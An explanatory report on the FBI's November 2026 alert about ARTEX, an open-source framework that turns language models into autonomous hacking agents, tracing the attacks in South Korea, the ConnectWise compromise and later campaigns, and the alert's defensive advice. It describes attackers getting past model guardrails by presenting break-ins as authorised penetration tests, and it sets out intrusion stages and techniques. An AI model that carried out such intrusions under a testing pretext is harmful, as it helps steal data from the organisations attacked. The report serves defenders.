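# The FBI's November 2026 warning about the ARTEX AI hacking tool and the CIA system breach disclosed eleven days later

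## What ARTEX is and what an FBI FLASH alert does

On 13 November 2026 the FBI published an alert about ARTEX, a freely available program that lets AI agents carry out the steps of a computer intrusion. On 24 November news organisations reported that intruders had broken into an unclassified analysis system used by the CIA and at least two other US intelligence agencies, reportedly with the same program. The breach itself happened before 24 November.

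A breach has an intrusion date, when attackers get in; a discovery date, when the victim notices; and a disclosure date, when the public learns of it. The first news reports on the intelligence agencies' system gave only the disclosure date. The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times article that broke the story, says only that the breach was discovered "recently" and gives no intrusion date. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026), which confirmed the breach in the trade publication CyberScoop the same day, gives no intrusion date either. The eleven days therefore run from the FBI's warning to the disclosure of the breach. They do not measure a warning-to-compromise gap, which is the time from a public warning to a later intrusion of the kind it described. There may be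 no such gap here, because attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August and could have been inside the system before the FBI published its warning.

### How the program works

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that reads and writes text and code. On its own, it can only produce text. ARTEX connects an LLM to software tools, making it an AI agent, which can take an action, see the result and choose the next step.

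The FBI's 13 November alert, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), outlines how ARTEX works. A person states a goal in ordinary language, and specialised agents turn it into commands and run them against the target. The agents use the results to choose the next step, then repeat the cycle with very little input from the person after the first instruction.

ARTEX has no model of its own and sends its queries to outside ones, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike compares the model to a car's engine and a program like ARTEX, which engineers call a harness, to the chassis and wheels. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that the program's ability to turn any large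 language model into a hacking tool alarmed security experts. Because of this design, ARTEX should improve whenever the models do, without anyone rewriting it. If one AI company cuts off an abusive customer, that customer can also switch to another company's model.

Defenders can see the cycle in their own records. The FBI's later notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), lists the signs of an agent at work: decisions come faster, failed requests are quickly altered and resent, and newly found passwords are used immediately. A skilled human intruder does all of this too, but more slowly and against fewer targets at once. Meyers and Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at the security company GitGuardian, both told ABC News that the weaknesses ARTEX exploits are old ones. Both men work for companies that sell protection, but the techniques the FBI observed support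 their claim, since they largely exploit familiar mistakes such as weak administrator passwords and services that require no login.

### A permitted test or a crime

Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission in order to find its weaknesses. Companies have long paid for it, and ARTEX's developer said the program was for authorised testing within an agreed scope.

Security testers and thieves both need software that finds weaknesses in a system and proves they can be exploited. Testers, unlike thieves, work under an agreement that sets which systems they may touch, how far they may go, and who may see the findings. A program that is given a target and a goal cannot reliably check whether such an agreement exists.

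The outside model's maker may have trained it to refuse to help with a break-in, but a user can describe the break-in as a test. The FBI says the most used models on attacker-controlled ARTEX installations came from DeepSeek's Flash family. They were capable and fairly cheap, and they showed no visible guardrails when the user presented the work as penetration testing. Some attackers also try to make the break-in look like a test to their victims. The FBI's later notice says their traffic may carry reassuring labels such as "authorized".

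Automated testing is still legitimate. The same notice recommends it because occasional tests by human experts measure only how well a network withstands attackers working at human speed.

### An intrusion, stage by stage

Suppose a company called Penhallow Tiles has a well-kept public website, an old ordering portal that a contractor built for the company's suppliers, and a server at head office that holds its customer records. Someone gives ARTEX the goal of obtaining those records.

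The agents begin with reconnaissance, or finding targets. They list everything Penhallow has exposed to the internet and look for whatever seems neglected. They find nothing useful on the website, but the portal, which nobody has updated since the contractor left, looks more promising. The FBI says ARTEX is good at finding this sort of system, a supplier portal or legacy service that gets less attention than the main application.

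The agents then try to get in by checking the portal for common errors. When one request fails, they read the error message and send a different request. Eventually they find a password that the contractor left in a file anyone can read, and they log in.

That password could change, so the intruder also needs another way back in. The agents might create a second account with a name that won't attract attention, or leave a small hidden program that lets them return. If Penhallow then fixes the portal, the intruder can still get in through that account or program.

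So far the intruder controls little more than a portal. Gaining privileged access means getting administrator-level control of a system or network, which lets someone create accounts, read other people's files and change security settings. On the portal's server, the agents find stored login details for a maintenance account. Years ago, somebody gave that account far more rights than it needed because working out the right ones would have taken longer.

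With those rights, the agents can start moving between machines, from the portal's server towards the one at head office. Intrusions sometimes fail at this point. The FBI reports that security software on the machines blocked several attempts to reach the central servers that manage a network's accounts.

If nothing blocks them, the agents copy the customer records to a computer that the intruder controls, a stage called exfiltration. Penhallow's website still works and its staff notice nothing. The company may find out weeks later, perhaps from a customer. This is one ordinary reason an intrusion may be discovered well after it happens.

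Real intrusions are less orderly than this. The agents may go back to looking around once they are inside, and the FBI lists that second look under a separate heading. But the story is realistic in that no single mistake at Penhallow was dramatic. The FBI describes AI-driven attacks as chaining together several minor misconfigurations to gain administrative control. Patient people could always do this, but an agent can try the combinations quickly and at many companies at the same time.

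The stages also help explain the alert's most quoted figure, that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In Penhallow's terms, that period ends with access to the maintenance account and excludes the move to head office and the copying of the records. The figure also describes only some intrusions, so it doesn't show how long a typical one takes.

The agents left traces: the network address they came from, the name of the hidden program, and the new account. Each is an indicator of compromise, a sign that an attacker may have been present. The FBI warns that an address an attacker used last month can belong to a harmless business today, and it advises organisations to check an indicator before blocking anything.

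### What a FLASH is for

A FLASH is an alert in which the FBI sends such indicators, along with a description of the attackers' methods, to the people who defend networks. The name stands for FBI Liaison Alert System, according to an FBI letter to the Justice Department's inspector general quoted by The Washington Times (2015). In the letter, the bureau said it had used these reports to share 70 declassified technical indicators "for immediate action to protect critical networks".

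Recipients of a FLASH alert decide whether to act on it. An earlier alert, the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances* (2025), says that its information comes without guarantees, that recipients may use it at their sole discretion, and that it is meant to help security professionals and system administrators. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US civilian government networks, also treats FLASH advice as optional. Its notice *FBI Releases IOCs Associated with BlackCat/ALPHV Ransomware* (2022) passed on a FLASH about a ransomware group and encouraged administrators to apply the advice. The FBI also uses the word "encourages" in the ARTEX alert.

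A public service announcement (PSA) is an FBI notice to the general public, issued through the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which takes reports of online crime. The FBI often releases PSAs and FLASH reports together. WaterISAC's *FBI Releases Multiple Alerts on Credential Theft and Evolving Ransomware Intrusion Techniques* (2026), a bulletin from a group that shares security information among water utilities, covers two FLASH reports and one PSA issued at about the same time in May. PSAs are meant for people who do not run networks, but the distinction is not always clear. The FBI's 5 December PSA on AI-driven attacks, which is meant to be read alongside the November FLASH, contains a long list of network addresses and advice on configuring cloud services that most of the public could not use.

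Federal civilian agencies are legally required to carry out a CISA directive, usually by a date set in the directive. Private companies are not bound by it. A FLASH creates no such obligation, though an agency administrator who ignores one may be making a bad decision.

The ARTEX alert was also marked TLP:CLEAR. The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels that tell recipients how widely they may share security information. CLEAR is the least restrictive label and allows anyone to read the document, forward it or post it online. Some FLASH alerts have tighter limits. The American Hospital Association's page *Cybersecurity Government Intelligence Reports* lists one marked GREEN, which allows sharing within a professional community but not in public. *FBI Shares IOCs Used in Consistent and Varied Targeting* (Snow, 2025) notes another, about attacks on the FBI's own public-facing networks,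 marked AMBER+STRICT, which keeps the contents inside the recipient's organisation. The TLP:CLEAR marking allowed anyone to read the ARTEX alert from 13 November on, but it doesn't show whether a given administrator did.

### "Super intelligence" and two kinds of open source

The FBI's alert says "super intelligence (SI)" where other publishers write "AI", because a presidential order requires it (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order on 29 September. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) notes that the order defines the new term as whatever "artificial intelligence" already covered in federal law, so an "SI-enabled" attack is an AI-enabled attack. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations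 or decisions towards goals that people have set. Elsewhere, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect well beyond the human, and readers who assume that meaning will be needlessly frightened by the alert.

The term "open source" is also confusing because it applies to both the tool and the breached system, in unrelated senses. Open-source intelligence comes from public or commercially sold material, such as news, social media, satellite images and data sold by brokers. The system in the November reports handled this kind of material, which is why officials could say that no classified information was at risk. Unclassified information can still be sensitive. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that an adversary would gain most from seeing what the analysts search for, because their searches reveal US priorities and blind spots. The Straits Times adds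 that data from commercial vendors can be highly revealing, especially when combined.

ARTEX is open-source, meaning its developer published the code for others to read, copy and change. When the developer took down the original in October, people who already had copies could still use, change and share them.

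## July to early November 2026: release, first attacks and researchers' reports

When the FBI published its alert on 13 November, ARTEX had been freely available for about three months. For more than five weeks, security companies had been publishing reports of attacks that used it, so administrators who followed those reports already knew the program existed.

### Release, removal and spread

A developer using the name "Autumn-27" released ARTEX on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The FBI dates the release to July 2026 and Greig dates it to August. The FBI also estimates that ARTEX collected 1,500 to 2,000 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, within ten weeks. If those ten weeks ended when the developer removed the program on 8 October, they began on 30 July, which would roughly fit both accounts. The FBI says attackers were using ARTEX by August at the latest, so they adopted it quickly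 whichever release date is right.

Greig reports that the Wall Street Journal identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. On 8 October, a day after CrowdStrike published its findings on attacks in South Korea, the developer said in a statement on GitHub that malicious actors had abused the tool, and denied any responsibility for their crimes. According to the FBI, the developer made the code unavailable the same day.

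The removal did little to stop ARTEX spreading. GitHub lets anyone make a fork, a copy that its new owner can develop separately. The FBI lists forks, localised variations, archived copies and a paid edition called ARTEX PRO among the versions still in circulation. On 12 November, TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* described attackers using one fork, AntiFox, to search for login details and break into accounts on Amazon's cloud service. On 23 November, more than six weeks after the developer withdrew ARTEX, several people who spoke to Cox (2026) for *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* were still offering it to anyone who wanted it.

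### South Korea and Japan

The first attacks to bring ARTEX wide attention hit South Korean financial firms. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) places the breaches between late September and early October. The targets included Shinhan Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank, according to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), which summarises an article by the security news site BleepingComputer. The attacks exposed customers' personal and credit card data and in some cases caused outages. The FBI later said the attacker took the personal information of about 67,000 people.

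The main published investigation is CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), dated 7 October. The company said it had identified infrastructure associated with the campaign. The attacker had left folders there open for anyone to read. Bot Mutiny reports that the folders held ARTEX configuration files, as well as session histories and memory files from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

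CrowdStrike had unusually good evidence because it could read the attacker's own records of which programs were running and which models those programs were calling. Investigators often have to reconstruct an intrusion from traces on the victim's systems, where an AI agent can look much like a person running ordinary scripts.

According to those records, ARTEX ran mainly on a DeepSeek model. The attacker also used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Grok 4.6 for additional Claude Code sessions. In *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, Coker (2026) wrote that the hacker used ARTEX and Claude, as did other reporters. That is a fair description of the software, but Claude Code is a harness, like ARTEX, and in at least some of these sessions it ran another company's model. Bot Mutiny notes that BleepingComputer's article doesn't identify the model used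 in the remaining sessions, so it is unclear how much of the work, if any, Anthropic's own models did.

CrowdStrike inferred the connection between these files and the banks because the targets in the attacker's records overlapped with the firms that earlier news reports had named as victims. BleepingComputer said this overlap allowed a high-confidence link.

The connection to a particular person is much weaker. While analysing the AI sessions and the infrastructure, CrowdStrike found personal details linked to the suspected attacker, which pointed to a 26-year-old in China's Guangdong province. The Straits Times' *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China* (2026) uses "may be", while Claims Journal's *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), published a day later, uses the stronger "likely". *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank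 breaches to AI tools* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike could not confirm the link to this person. The details might belong to the attacker or to someone whose account the attacker had borrowed, or the attacker might have made them up.

The motive is also in some doubt. The FBI calls the Korean attacks financially motivated, but Bot Mutiny says the attacker's records show no specific plan to make money. Both could be true if the attacker took the data first and meant to look for buyers later.

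Greig reports that ARTEX was also "implicated" in attacks on Japanese financial institutions, and that the attacks in South Korea and Japan caused national scandals. But Greig names no Japanese victim and gives no dates or number of people affected. The FBI's summary lists two notable campaigns, the South Korean one and the ConnectWise compromise, and omits Japan. The Japanese attacks suggest that the problem extended beyond South Korea, but these accounts support little more than that.

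### The ConnectWise compromise

ConnectWise makes software for managing other organisations' IT. Its Cloud Backup service connects to customers' accounts on Microsoft 365, Microsoft's online email and office software, and needs standing permission to read whatever it copies. An attacker who takes over the service's credentials can try to use that permission at every customer. Security researchers call this a supply-chain compromise because the attacker reaches many organisations through one supplier they trust.

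Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), published on 21 October, attributes the attack to a group Microsoft calls Storm-0940. The group has been active since 2021, and Microsoft considers it aligned with the Chinese state. Kapko's *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (2026) sets out the sequence of events.

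Storm-0940 began with password spraying, which means trying a few likely passwords against many accounts. Over four days ending on 14 October, it targeted 327 accounts at eight organisations. Microsoft observed more than 151,000 failed attempts, with a peak of 2,900 a minute, and the campaign was unsuccessful. The next day the group began targeting ConnectWise. It used AI agents and the same infrastructure to break into the Microsoft 365 environments of a series of Cloud Backup customers. ConnectWise shut down services on 17 October and began restoring them in phases on 21 October.

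At 2,900 attempts a minute, the group would have made all 151,000 attempts in under an hour. The spraying lasted four days, so it must have been far slower for most of that time. Microsoft gave the same speed for the ConnectWise attack, in which it said the group had reached over 2,250 tenants with the help of ARTEX. A tenant is one organisation's separate area within Microsoft 365. Both attacks may have peaked at the same speed, or Microsoft's sentence may combine the speed of the failed attack with the reach of the successful one.

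Attackers could already guess passwords quickly with simple scripts before AI agents existed, so the agents' activity after signing in is the more interesting part of Microsoft's account. After some of the sign-ins worked, agents in some customer environments explored the organisation's directory of users, added credentials to applications so that they could return, and made changes involving privileged roles. A simple script could do any one of these things if its author knew in advance what it would find, but an agent can examine an unfamiliar organisation and work out which of them to try.

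The claim about the number of tenants also changed as others repeated it. According to the FBI, the compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 of them. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Links ConnectWise Cloud Backup Compromise to AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026) gives a narrower version, in which Storm-0940 used compromised Cloud Backup identities to attempt sign-ins at that many tenants. The narrower version fits better with the rest of what Microsoft said. Kapko reports that Microsoft did not say how many customers the group had compromised, and warned that a successful sign-in doesn't necessarily mean anyone read or stole data. Microsoft did find follow-on activity in "multiple" environments. The 2,250 figure is a poor guide to how many organisations suffered real harm, which could be a handful or hundreds.

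Microsoft was well placed to observe the sign-ins and the later changes, because both happened on its own service, but it had to infer who was responsible. The shared infrastructure is a good reason to think that one group carried out both the spraying and the ConnectWise attack. It is much weaker evidence that the group works with the Chinese state, and Kapko's article doesn't give the evidence for that claim.

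Microsoft said that Storm-0940 had used ARTEX from as early as September against hundreds of organisations, in sectors that included government, the military, defence companies and think tanks. Igor Tsyganskiy, an executive vice president at Microsoft, wrote on the day of the report that a wave of AI-driven attacks had been under way since early October and that the ConnectWise attack was "one of many". Public bodies therefore had notice, more than three weeks before the FBI's alert, that attackers were using ARTEX against organisations like theirs.

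### Where "under three hours" comes from

The FBI's alert gives no victim or date for its three-hour figure, but it cites the same footnote for that figure and for the 2,250 ConnectWise tenants, a number that came from Microsoft. The three-hour figure therefore probably comes from Microsoft's report, or from another document that repeats Microsoft's findings.

The ConnectWise compromise itself may not have taken under three hours, because a single document can describe several intrusions and Microsoft was writing about a campaign against hundreds of organisations. The footnote suggests that the FBI took the figure from somebody else's research and did not time an intrusion in one of its own cases. That is no reason to disbelieve the figure, but it means that the FBI's use of it is not independent confirmation of the research.

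Cruz, Bareil and colleagues (2026), who work for Unit 42, the research and incident-response group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had already made a similar claim on 2 September. In *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, they described an attacker who used autonomous AI agents to breach a company's network "in a matter of hours". They name no tool in their summary of the case, so the attack cannot safely be attributed to ARTEX. The case is still some evidence that intrusions at roughly this speed were happening before most defenders had heard of ARTEX.

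### Counting consoles

On 5 November the company Censys published an estimate of how many copies of ARTEX were running. Censys had detected 1,465 internet-connected computers with exposed copies of the program, according to Lake's *ARTEX* (2026).

Censys scans the public internet and records what responds at each address. Operators control ARTEX through a console, or control panel. If an operator leaves the console open to the internet, a scanner can connect to it and recognise ARTEX from its reply. A count of this kind is the number of addresses that gave that reply.

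The FBI gives a slightly higher figure of over 1,600 exposed consoles as of early November, which Greig also attributes to Censys. Censys revised its report on 9 November and may have counted again. The two figures may also count different things, since one host can run more than one console.

A bigger problem is that the number of consoles doesn't measure the number of attacks. Censys would count a console that a student installed on a rented server out of curiosity, tried on a practice machine and forgot to switch off. It would also count consoles set up by professional testers and by researchers studying the program. Meanwhile, a group like Storm-0940 could target hundreds of organisations from a few consoles behind a firewall, and Censys would see none of them. Because firewalls can hide consoles, the FBI thinks the total number of installations is probably much higher than the count.

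So the count includes harmless users and misses careful attackers. The evidence from South Korea has a similar bias. CrowdStrike could read that attacker's files only because the attacker had left them open. Much of what researchers learned about ARTEX in these months came from careless users, and more careful groups may use it differently.

The count is more useful for judging the effect of the removal. Four weeks after the developer took down the original, well over a thousand copies were still running where anyone could find them.

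### Spies, thieves and other tools

Reports came faster from late October. On 29 October CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) described a spying operation against multiple high-value targets. CrowdStrike uses the name "Panda" for groups that it connects to China. The group combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. Within about three weeks, researchers had described the use of ARTEX, a free program, by a data thief who may have been working alone, a group that Microsoft ties to the Chinese state, and an espionage group.

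The next day Google published *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), a long, detailed guide to help defenders limit the damage from ARTEX and similar programs. The guide, written by Google's threat researchers and its incident-response company Mandiant, came out two weeks before the FBI issued its own advice.

*Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) recounts earlier warnings from Wiz, a cloud security company that is part of Google. Wiz first reported that Storm-0940 was trying to use ARTEX for supply-chain attacks elsewhere in the software industry. A week later it described the recurring signs of AI agents at work. At the end of October it linked nine incidents at platforms for AI developers to what it called an agentic attack trend. These incidents are weaker evidence about ARTEX, since an attack can be agentic without involving it.

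On 9 November, Ofonagoro (2026) reported findings from the security company Check Point about criminal use of ARTEX in *ARTEX AI Agents Steal Credentials and Signing Certificates*. Software makers use signing certificates to prove that a program came from them. A criminal who steals one can make malicious software look as if a trusted company wrote it, so losing a certificate is more worrying than losing an ordinary password.

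On 12 November, Unit 42 published another report, *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), about attackers using Cairn, a different open-source framework for AI agents. This is arguably worse news for defenders than another report on ARTEX would have been, because attackers would still have had Cairn even if every copy of ARTEX had disappeared in October.

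Amazon and the networking company Cisco also published reports on 13 November, the same day as the FBI. *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), from Cisco's security researchers, Talos, warned that tools of this type lower the skill an attacker needs. Each call that ARTEX makes to an outside model costs money. Amazon's study, as Greig describes it, found that groups with links to China were stealing the keys customers use to access AI models. They charged their own model use to the stolen keys, and used the models to search for more keys. Such an operation can keep growing at its victims' expense, so the cost of running a model does less to limit it.

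Amazon also described a campaign in which attackers used live deepfake video to get past cryptocurrency exchanges' identity checks. CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, interpreted the campaigns Amazon found as a sign that programs like ARTEX had gone from experimental use to sustained operations that need very little human involvement.

Nearly all of this research comes from companies that sell security products or cloud services, and they stand to gain business when people are alarmed. McCarthy and Ramati's claim of "explosive growth" in successful attacks therefore needs figures to support it. A count of failed sign-ins or the contents of an attacker's folder would be harder to exaggerate, and the companies' central claim, that several unconnected groups were breaking into organisations with ARTEX, rests mostly on evidence of that kind.

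### Public warnings before 13 November

CrowdStrike's report on South Korea came out 37 days before the FBI's alert. The list below leaves out Amazon and Cisco Talos, which published on the same day as the FBI. It includes two reports in which Unit 42 warns of attacks by AI agents, though neither is about ARTEX.

| Date (2026) | Source | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September | Cruz and colleagues | AI agents helped an attacker breach a company network within hours; the summary names no tool |
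| 7 October | CrowdStrike | An unknown attacker used ARTEX against South Korean financial firms |
| 21 October | Microsoft | Storm-0940 used ARTEX in the ConnectWise compromise and against hundreds of organisations |
| 29 October | CrowdStrike | An espionage group used ARTEX against high-value targets |
| 30 October | Google | Advice on defending against ARTEX and similar programs |
| By the end of October | Wiz, as McCarthy and Ramati recount | Storm-0940 tried to use ARTEX against other software companies |
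| 5 November | Lake | Censys found 1,465 hosts running exposed copies of ARTEX |
| 9 November | Check Point, as Ofonagoro reports | Criminals used ARTEX to steal login details and signing certificates |
| 12 November | TechRadar | Attackers used AntiFox, a fork of ARTEX, to break into cloud accounts |
| 12 November | Unit 42 | Attackers used Cairn, a different framework, against semiconductor, defence and civil society organisations |

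## 13 November 2026: what the FBI advisory said

The FBI published FLASH-20261113-001 on a Friday. It opened with campaigns that security companies had covered in their reports since early October. The later pages were more useful to people who had read those reports, because they sorted the attackers' techniques by stage of intrusion and told organisations how to respond.

In its summary, the FBI says that various attackers had used ARTEX since at least August in campaigns "targeting organizations globally". It lists ten sectors: financial services, government, technology, defence, semiconductors, energy, healthcare, manufacturing, telecommunications and law. "Targeting" can mean anything from a failed password guess to the theft of a customer database. Greig's article on the alert, published the same day, opened with the stronger claim that criminals and states were using the tool "to breach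 government agencies and dozens of critical sectors".

The alert's three-hour figure comes from Microsoft, as its footnote suggested. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reported on 22 October that Storm-0940 had in multiple instances gone from initial targeting to privileged access in less than three hours. Microsoft also said that most of the group's targeting had failed, although the group had gained lasting privileged access at many organisations. The FBI repeated the speed in its summary but left out the failures, so readers can't tell from the summary how often attacks succeeded.

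The rest of the summary covers the thefts in South Korea, the ConnectWise compromise and the copies of ARTEX that remained after the original was removed. The FBI then encourages organisations to follow its advice, particularly those that have internet-facing applications, self-service portals, cloud systems or connections to suppliers.

### Which models the attackers chose

The FBI classes DeepSeek, GLM, Grok and Kimi, four of the models that ARTEX can use, as "open-source or Chinese-origin", although Grok comes from the American company xAI. Chinese models were the most common on attackers' installations, with DeepSeek's Flash models well ahead of the others.

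The FBI attributed DeepSeek's popularity to its capability, price and lack of visible guardrails. These reasons are plausible, but the FBI inferred what attackers wanted from what they used. The sample is also narrow. Todd's *FBI ARTEX Alert* describes a Check Point study that drew on the databases of ten exposed ARTEX servers. The FBI cites two sources for its finding about models, and cites one of them again for the South Korean attacks, where the attacker is known to have relied on DeepSeek. A few careless operators could greatly affect such a result.

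Even so, the finding means American AI companies can do only a limited amount about ARTEX. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's models got better at refusing to help with break-ins, that wouldn't affect an attacker who already used a DeepSeek model.

### The five risks

The FBI next sets out five risks, which it bases on what ARTEX had already done and on its continuing spread.

The FBI first says that small groups can now attack more targets than before and run several campaigns at once, because agents do the slow work of finding and testing weaknesses. Microsoft's account of hundreds of targets is consistent with this, though a group aligned with the Chinese state may not be small.

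Agents also change which systems are worth attacking. The FBI's examples of neglected systems include supplier portals like Penhallow's and other old services, the servers behind mobile apps, tools for employees and sales staff, connections to other companies' software, and applications that separate business units built for themselves. An organisation usually watches its main website closely because customers complain when it fails, but a sales team's old ordering tool may run for years without anyone looking at it. Human attackers might not have spent an afternoon on such a tool, but an agent can check it with a few more calls to a model.

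The third risk is that attackers reach a well-defended organisation through a weaker one it trusts. The FBI says agents have used exposed cloud credentials to modify the systems that distribute an iOS app. Someone who controls those systems may be able to send a tampered app to everyone who installs it. The FBI adds that agents "can systematically map trust relationships between organizations" and move from a small supplier into a larger company's network.

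The security company Barracuda had described a case of this kind two days before the alert. According to TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026), criminals using ARTEX found an exposed credential belonging to an outside service. Barracuda had stopped working with the vendor but had never revoked the credential. That credential led the attackers to stores of other credentials, which Barracuda uses to collect data from its customers' systems. Barracuda's logs were not detailed enough to rule out that the attackers had accessed these credentials, so the company replaced them all.

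Fourth, the FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise "execute sophisticated campaigns". Users don't need to know how to exploit a flaw or interpret a failed request, but they still have to install the program, buy or steal access to a model, pick a target and find some use for the stolen data. The best-documented campaign is poor evidence of what novices can do, because Storm-0940, which ran it, had been active since 2021. The attacker in South Korea is a somewhat better example of a novice, having left working files in folders anyone could open.

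The last risk is that defenders have less time. ARTEX sends large volumes of unusual traffic that may set off alarms, but the FBI worries that attackers may reach their objective before defenders can coordinate a response. An alarm only helps if somebody reads it, decides that it is real, finds out who may shut down the affected account and gets that person to do it. Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck told Todd that organisations should check whether getting approval to disable a compromised application takes longer than the attack would. *What is ARTEX? What to know about FBI's recent AI warning* (Newsweek, 2026) lists only four risks and omits this one, although it most affects how a security team should organise its work.

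### What the attackers did at each stage

The FBI then lists the techniques it says attackers used and matches them to ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods kept by the non-profit MITRE. The last row below, on hiding traffic and moving data out, is based on *FBI Warns Hackers Are Weaponizing ARTEX AI Framework to Launch Autonomous Cyberattacks* (Eswar, 2026).

| Stage | What the agents did |
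|---|---|
| First reconnaissance | Scanned websites and tested what stolen cloud credentials would let them do |
| Getting in | Exploited flawed web applications, used weak or leaked passwords, and came in through partners' access |
| Staying in | Installed remote-control programs, took over accounts and added credentials to existing applications |
| Gaining privileges | Created administrator accounts, used powerful cloud roles and stole passwords and keys |
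| Looking around inside | Listed more than 110,000 entries in a directory of users and machines, and looked for computers without a particular security product |
| Moving between machines | Tried to reach the central servers that manage a network's accounts |
| Hiding traffic and moving data out | Relayed traffic through home internet connections and anonymity networks, and sent output to changing web addresses |

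Many of the entry points were faults in web applications. Some applications treat whatever a visitor types as a trusted command or database query. Others don't ask for a login, or contain an administrator's password in code that every visitor's browser downloads. Todd points out that weaknesses like these are not unpatched CVEs (publicly catalogued software flaws that organisations fix by installing an update). Hogue-Spears told Todd that no vendor will ship a patch for a password that an organisation's own programmers wrote into the code. An organisation could install every update on the day it comes out and still be vulnerable to several of the attacks on the FBI's list.

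Other attackers logged in using leaked passwords, stolen settings for remote-access software and administrator accounts with weak passwords. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust told Todd that ARTEX "is not breaking in so much as logging in" with keys it finds, including ones that belong to forgotten service accounts. A service account lets one program use another, and because no person regularly signs in with it, an intruder's use of it may go unnoticed. BeyondTrust has a commercial interest in this diagnosis because it sells products for controlling such accounts, but the FBI's list supports what Haber said.

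Two organisations can also agree to accept each other's logins, for instance so that a supplier's staff can work in a customer's system. The FBI says attackers took over vendors' credentials and used such arrangements to get into other organisations. In the ConnectWise attack, according to Todd, Storm-0940 used compromised credentials for ConnectWise applications that customers had already approved. It signed in as the application, so the attack did not require a mistake by the customer's staff at the time. The FBI's list of five risks includes, without a footnote, the claim that agents can exploit trust between organisations, but these observed techniques support it.

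What an attacker can do with a stolen cloud credential depends on its permissions. The FBI saw AI agents test stolen credentials with automatic checks that took less than a second each. Some credentials let attackers start new machines and give them more powerful roles than the attackers had themselves.

These methods are mostly old ones, combined quickly. In a social media post on 17 November, quoted by Newsweek, the FBI warned of attackers "using SI to run familiar techniques at machine speed". Existing security principles are therefore enough for defenders to respond to ARTEX.

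The first stage on the FBI's list, before the attackers got in, includes testing cloud credentials they already held, so some intrusions began with working credentials. If Microsoft's fastest cases were among them, the three-hour figure would be less remarkable than if the agents had started with only a company's name. The FBI doesn't say how those cases began.

The FBI advisory is unclear about which attempts to reach the central account servers were blocked by security software. It lists four methods that attackers tried, then adds "blocked by endpoint protection" in brackets. Todd takes the bracket to cover the attempts in general, while Eswar applies it only to the last method. Elsewhere in the list, the FBI says attackers stole the key that a Windows network uses to verify its users' logins, which lets whoever holds it impersonate almost anyone on that network. So at least one set of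 defences failed at about the same point where others worked.

### Indicators and signs of an AI model

The FBI's indicators of compromise include network addresses and a website that resells access to AI models. Todd reports that some of them cover a newer campaign by a group Microsoft calls Storm-3358, which sought money and was still active on 6 November, a week before the alert.

Addresses like these are most useful for checking whether one of the known groups has already been inside a network. They are less useful for detecting or stopping the next attacker, who can run ARTEX from a new server. The FBI told organisations to look beyond the published addresses.

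It also asked victims to report signs that somebody was using an AI model at their expense or from inside their network, such as connections to model providers, software that resells model access, or an unexplained rise in the bill. However, ARTEX calls its model from wherever the program is running, which will often be the attacker's own server. Victims can expect to see these calls only if the attacker runs ARTEX on their machines or pays for the calls with their account. Staff at many organisations also use AI models all day, so such traffic is weak evidence of an attack by itself. Eswar says the FBI advised investigating it alongside other suspicious behaviour.

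Finding ARTEX does not identify the attacker either. Microsoft has cautioned, as Todd notes, that many unrelated groups use the program.

### What the FBI told organisations to do

The FBI's advice starts with reducing what an organisation exposes to the internet. Newsweek lists the main steps as making an inventory of internet-facing applications, restricting access to the pages from which staff manage cloud systems and network devices, and turning off simple password logins for publishing software where nobody needs them. The FBI also suggests controlling who may assign public network addresses and installing web applications as sealed packages, which makes it harder for an intruder to alter their files in place.

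A second group of measures concerns identity. The FBI advises organisations to give applications only the permissions they need and to watch for new credentials on existing applications. Todd adds that the FBI wants organisations to review sign-ins by applications separately from sign-ins by people. Microsoft's account service, Entra, keeps the two in different logs, so a team that checked only staff sign-ins could have missed the ConnectWise attack. The FBI also recommends searching for an affected application by its ID number, because its display name is less reliable.

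The FBI told ConnectWise customers to keep the affected connections disabled until ConnectWise explained how to restore service, and not to delete the applications as a first response. Disabling an application shuts the attacker out and leaves its settings for investigators to examine, but deleting it may destroy evidence of what the attacker changed.

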